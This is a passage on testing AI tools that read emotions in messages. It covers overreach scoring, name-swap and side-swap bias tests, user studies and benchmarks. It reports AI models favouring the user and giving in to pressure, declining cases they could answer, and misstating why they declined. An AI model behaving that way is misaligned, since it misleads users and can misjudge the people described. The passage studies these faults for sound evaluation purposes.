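| "Your manager is annoyed" | 3, what they feel | No |
| "that you challenged the plan" | 4, why they feel it | No |
| "being passive-aggressive" | 5, what kind of person they are | No |
| "Keep your distance for a few days" | Advice that assumes level 3 | No |

The count should include the advice because a user who follows it will act as though the manager is angry, even if the rest of the answer is heavily hedged.

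People can label a few hundred answers, and a language model can label the rest if its instructions are strict. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), which looks for statements about mental states in conversations between users and AI assistants, has its model quote the shortest passage that supports each label, so a person can easily check it. To decide whether the evidence supports a claim, a developer can adapt the test in *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which checks whether a set of given facts implies a statement about someone's intentions. By that test, the five-word message and the employee's account don't imply that the manager is annoyed.

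Coders need a separate rule for hedged answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses videos of physical events, counts a model as having answered if it expresses doubt but still commits to an answer. By the same rule, "I'm not sure, but your manager sounds angry" counts as an interpretation, and "I can't tell from this" counts as a refusal. The coder should also record how strong the hedge is, because "probably annoyed" claims too much if the probability found in testing is 30 percent.

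Overreach varies in severity. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations in which users push for the answer they want, grades failures partly by what would change if the worst sentence were deleted. A failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same, and more serious if the user would come away with a different conclusion. By this test, a stray "they seem irritated" in a sensible answer would be a milder failure than an accusation on which all the advice depends.

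Before trusting an automatic coder, the developer should compare its labels with people's. Cheng and colleagues had a model label whether answers considered the other person's point of view, and two experts labelled 100 of the same answers. The experts agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. One agreed with the model 85 percent of the time, and the other 94 percent.

The overreach count doesn't measure whether a reading is right. "Many people would read this as cheerful" stays at level two but is still a bad reading of the manager's message. The developer should also count the opposite fault, where the system describes only the cue or declines to interpret it when tested evidence would support a reading.

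### Change only the person described

A developer can test whether a tool treats people differently by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. If the tool labels "Fine. Do it your way." as annoyed when it comes from Keisha and relaxed when it comes from Emily, the name caused the difference.

But changing a name can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to race or gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI in emergency medicine, therefore also swaps names within a group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah, both typical of Black women. It also tests one version that changes the gender but keeps the name, and another that removes both. If swapping Keisha for Aaliyah changes as many answers as swapping Keisha for Emily, the tool is unstable, but the test hasn't shown racial bias.

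*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a swap test on the relevant question, "How does this person feel?" The researchers gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, changed only the gender, and compared how often each of 26 emotions came up for men and women. Of 155 comparisons, four were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. This is weak evidence of bias, although Herbert and colleagues treat the bias as a problem that needs fixing.

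Total counts of each emotion could also miss a real bias. Suppose that stating gender in the input changes a model's reading of 100 women from angry to sad, and of another 100 from sad to angry. The totals stay the same, but 200 women get a different reading because of their gender. A developer should compare the readings for each case with and without gender stated, and count how many change.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made that comparison for yes-or-no decisions such as loans and promotions. Adding race and gender to a description shifted GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, in either direction, which is enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into 98 percent or 2 percent. Some of that shift may come from any change in wording, and the Keisha-and-Aaliyah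 comparison would show how much. Telling the model to ignore race and gender made its answers less like the ones it gave when it didn't know them.

Neurotype needs a different test. If the employee adds that the manager is autistic, a good tool might change its reading, because a blunt message may be that person's ordinary way of writing. Requiring identical answers would prevent the tool from using relevant background. A better test is whether the reading moves closer to what autistic writers say they felt. A tool fails this test if it only becomes vaguer or starts attributing anger to autistic people who report none.

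Swap tests work less well for faces and voices, because nobody can change a person's neurotype in a recording. Instead, the developer needs recordings of many people from each group and should compare how often the tool finds anger in those who said they weren't angry. This comparison can also reveal a tool that is equally wrong about everybody, which any swap test can miss.

### Tell the same quarrel from each side

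Klem and Peters described each quarrel to models from each person's point of view to test whether the models favor the user. But such accounts usually differ in their details, so some of the change in a model's verdict may be justified.

Christian and Mazor removed that difference. For each of 60 disputes, they wrote an account from each side and always gave the model both, changing only which account they labelled "my side" and which came first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, favoured the user's side in all 60. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but favoured the other side in a minority of disputes. When instructed not to be biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user on average. A developer who checks only the average could therefore judge a model fair when it favours the user in some disputes and the other person in others.

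This design needs one change to test emotion readings. Only one person may be to blame for a quarrel, but the manager and the employee can both be annoyed, so finding annoyance on both sides isn't a contradiction. The test should instead compare readings of a single message. The employee asks what the manager's message "Fine. Do it your way." means, and then the manager asks how it comes across, with identical background. If the tool calls the message hostile when the employee asks and businesslike when the manager asks, it is adjusting its reading to suit the person asking.

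Testers should run these tests on the product customers use, and more than once. Klem and Peters put each question to the chatbots' consumer websites three times, each in a new conversation. The result for a pair of one-word verdicts was the same all three times in 91 percent of cases, but scores for longer answers were the same in only 76 percent. People should also check some of the automatic scoring. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, human scores on some measures changed by up to 0.36 when the researchers told the story from the other side, while the automatic scores changed by no more than 0.16.

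### Test it on users and on the people described

None of this shows how users interpret an answer. To test that, the developer can show users the answer about the manager, then ask what share of readers would think the message sounds annoyed and how likely it is that the manager is annoyed. If the answer is based on a panel in which 70 percent of readers chose "annoyed", users should say about 70 percent to the first question. If they also say 70 percent to the second, they have mistaken a claim about readers for a claim about the manager, and the wording should be revised.

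The participants should be people who would use the product, not a general online panel. Randomly assigning them to receive a plain answer, a hedged answer or no tool would provide the comparison that trials of these products have lacked. Such a trial would need far more people than most studies of assistive tools have had. It would need about 170 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40 to 55 percent in the share who check with the other person.

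Tests should count how often users check an interpretation by asking the other person, because this is often the best thing a user can do. But more checking isn't always better. Someone who asks a manager "Are you annoyed?" every day will soon annoy the manager. A good tool should lead people to check more often when the evidence is unclear.

The people described have to take part as well. I would recruit pairs who already write to each other, such as colleagues or friends, and get consent from both:

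1. The sender privately records what they felt when writing each message.
2. The recipient guesses the sender's feeling without help.
3. The recipient reads the tool's answer, guesses again, and says what they would do next.
4. The sender sees the tool's answer and says whether it is accurate, whether it is fair, and whether they mind the recipient having read it.

The order matters because a sender who first reads a fluent explanation of their own message might be persuaded by it. Comparing the recipient's two guesses shows whether the tool improved on what they would have thought anyway. The sender can also object to a correct reading. For example, "Your manager is annoyed because of trouble at home" might be true but too private to share with the employee.

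The researchers shouldn't pass on a sender's private report without permission, particularly when the recipient is the sender's boss. People who volunteer in pairs probably get on better than most, and may write more carefully when they know researchers will read the messages. The researchers would therefore learn little from the study about hostile relationships, where a wrong reading could do the most damage.

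### What existing benchmarks cover

No benchmark described here covers this whole procedure, but several cover part of it. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 2,742 yes-or-no questions about emotion psychology and about emotions in text, images, speech and video. The questions come in pairs, one true and one containing an invention, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Emotion-LLaMA, a model built for emotion tasks, tended to say yes. It got 73 percent of the true questions right but only 33 percent of the invented ones, and both right in 15 percent of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got both right in 45 percent of pairs.

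High scores on such questions may not carry over to conversation. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 54 percent on the English test questions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 44 percent, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked second in open-ended English dialogue and GPT-5 ranked eighth.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), the source of the test that Klem and Peters adapted, counts indirect language as a sign of flattering the user. That measure suits advice to someone who has behaved badly. But a developer who tuned an emotion tool to lower this score might make the tool sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

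The conversations by Pulipaka and colleagues come closest to the employee's situation. They illustrate their rules with a team leader who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. They ran 390 scenarios on eight models from 2026 to test whether the models gave in to the user. The failure rate ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures they cite, 94 percent came after the first reply, so a test that stops after one answer would miss most of them.

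| Benchmark | Useful for testing | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Declining when there is no answer | Harm to the person described |
| Xing and colleagues | A habit of saying yes or no | Confidence levels and refusals |
| *Fluent but Unfeeling* | Matching what writers say they felt | Short messages with little background |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Unsupported blame under pressure | What the other person really felt |

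### Passing by hedging everything

A chatbot that answered every question with "It could mean many things, and only they know how they feel" would pass most of the tests above, but nobody would have any reason to use it. It would never claim too much. It would treat Keisha and Emily alike, give the manager and the employee the same answer, and correctly decline to answer every case that has no answer. If it added the base rate, it would also be perfectly calibrated.

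A developer can prevent this by setting minimum standards for usefulness as well as limits on overreach. The system should get a lower Brier score than it would by always stating the base rate. It should give a reading when nearly all observers agree on one, and answer easy cases plainly. Users who read its answers should judge other people's emotions more accurately than users who don't.

Another check is to make the system choose in the cases where it declined. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) did this with questions that had two possible answers. On questions where models had picked "Unknown," they were right about 66 percent of the time once that option was removed, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When researchers asked the models why they had declined, the responses attributed this to the question at least 94.6 percent of the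 time, so a chatbot's explanation of its own caution can't replace the test.

Still, whether the models should have answered depends on how bad a wrong reading is compared with silence. If it is five times as bad, a model should answer only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be right, so declining was correct for models that were right 66 percent of the time. A system is too cautious only if its forced answers are right more often than the threshold.

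Fixing one fault can cause another. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, it gave in to users in 7 percent of scenarios instead of 64. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, it ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their own feelings in 42 percent, up from 5.5. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced giving in from 64 to 25 percent without increasing the other fault, though the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules. A company that adjusts its product this way should set aside some cases that it never uses for tuning and run the whole test on them before each release.
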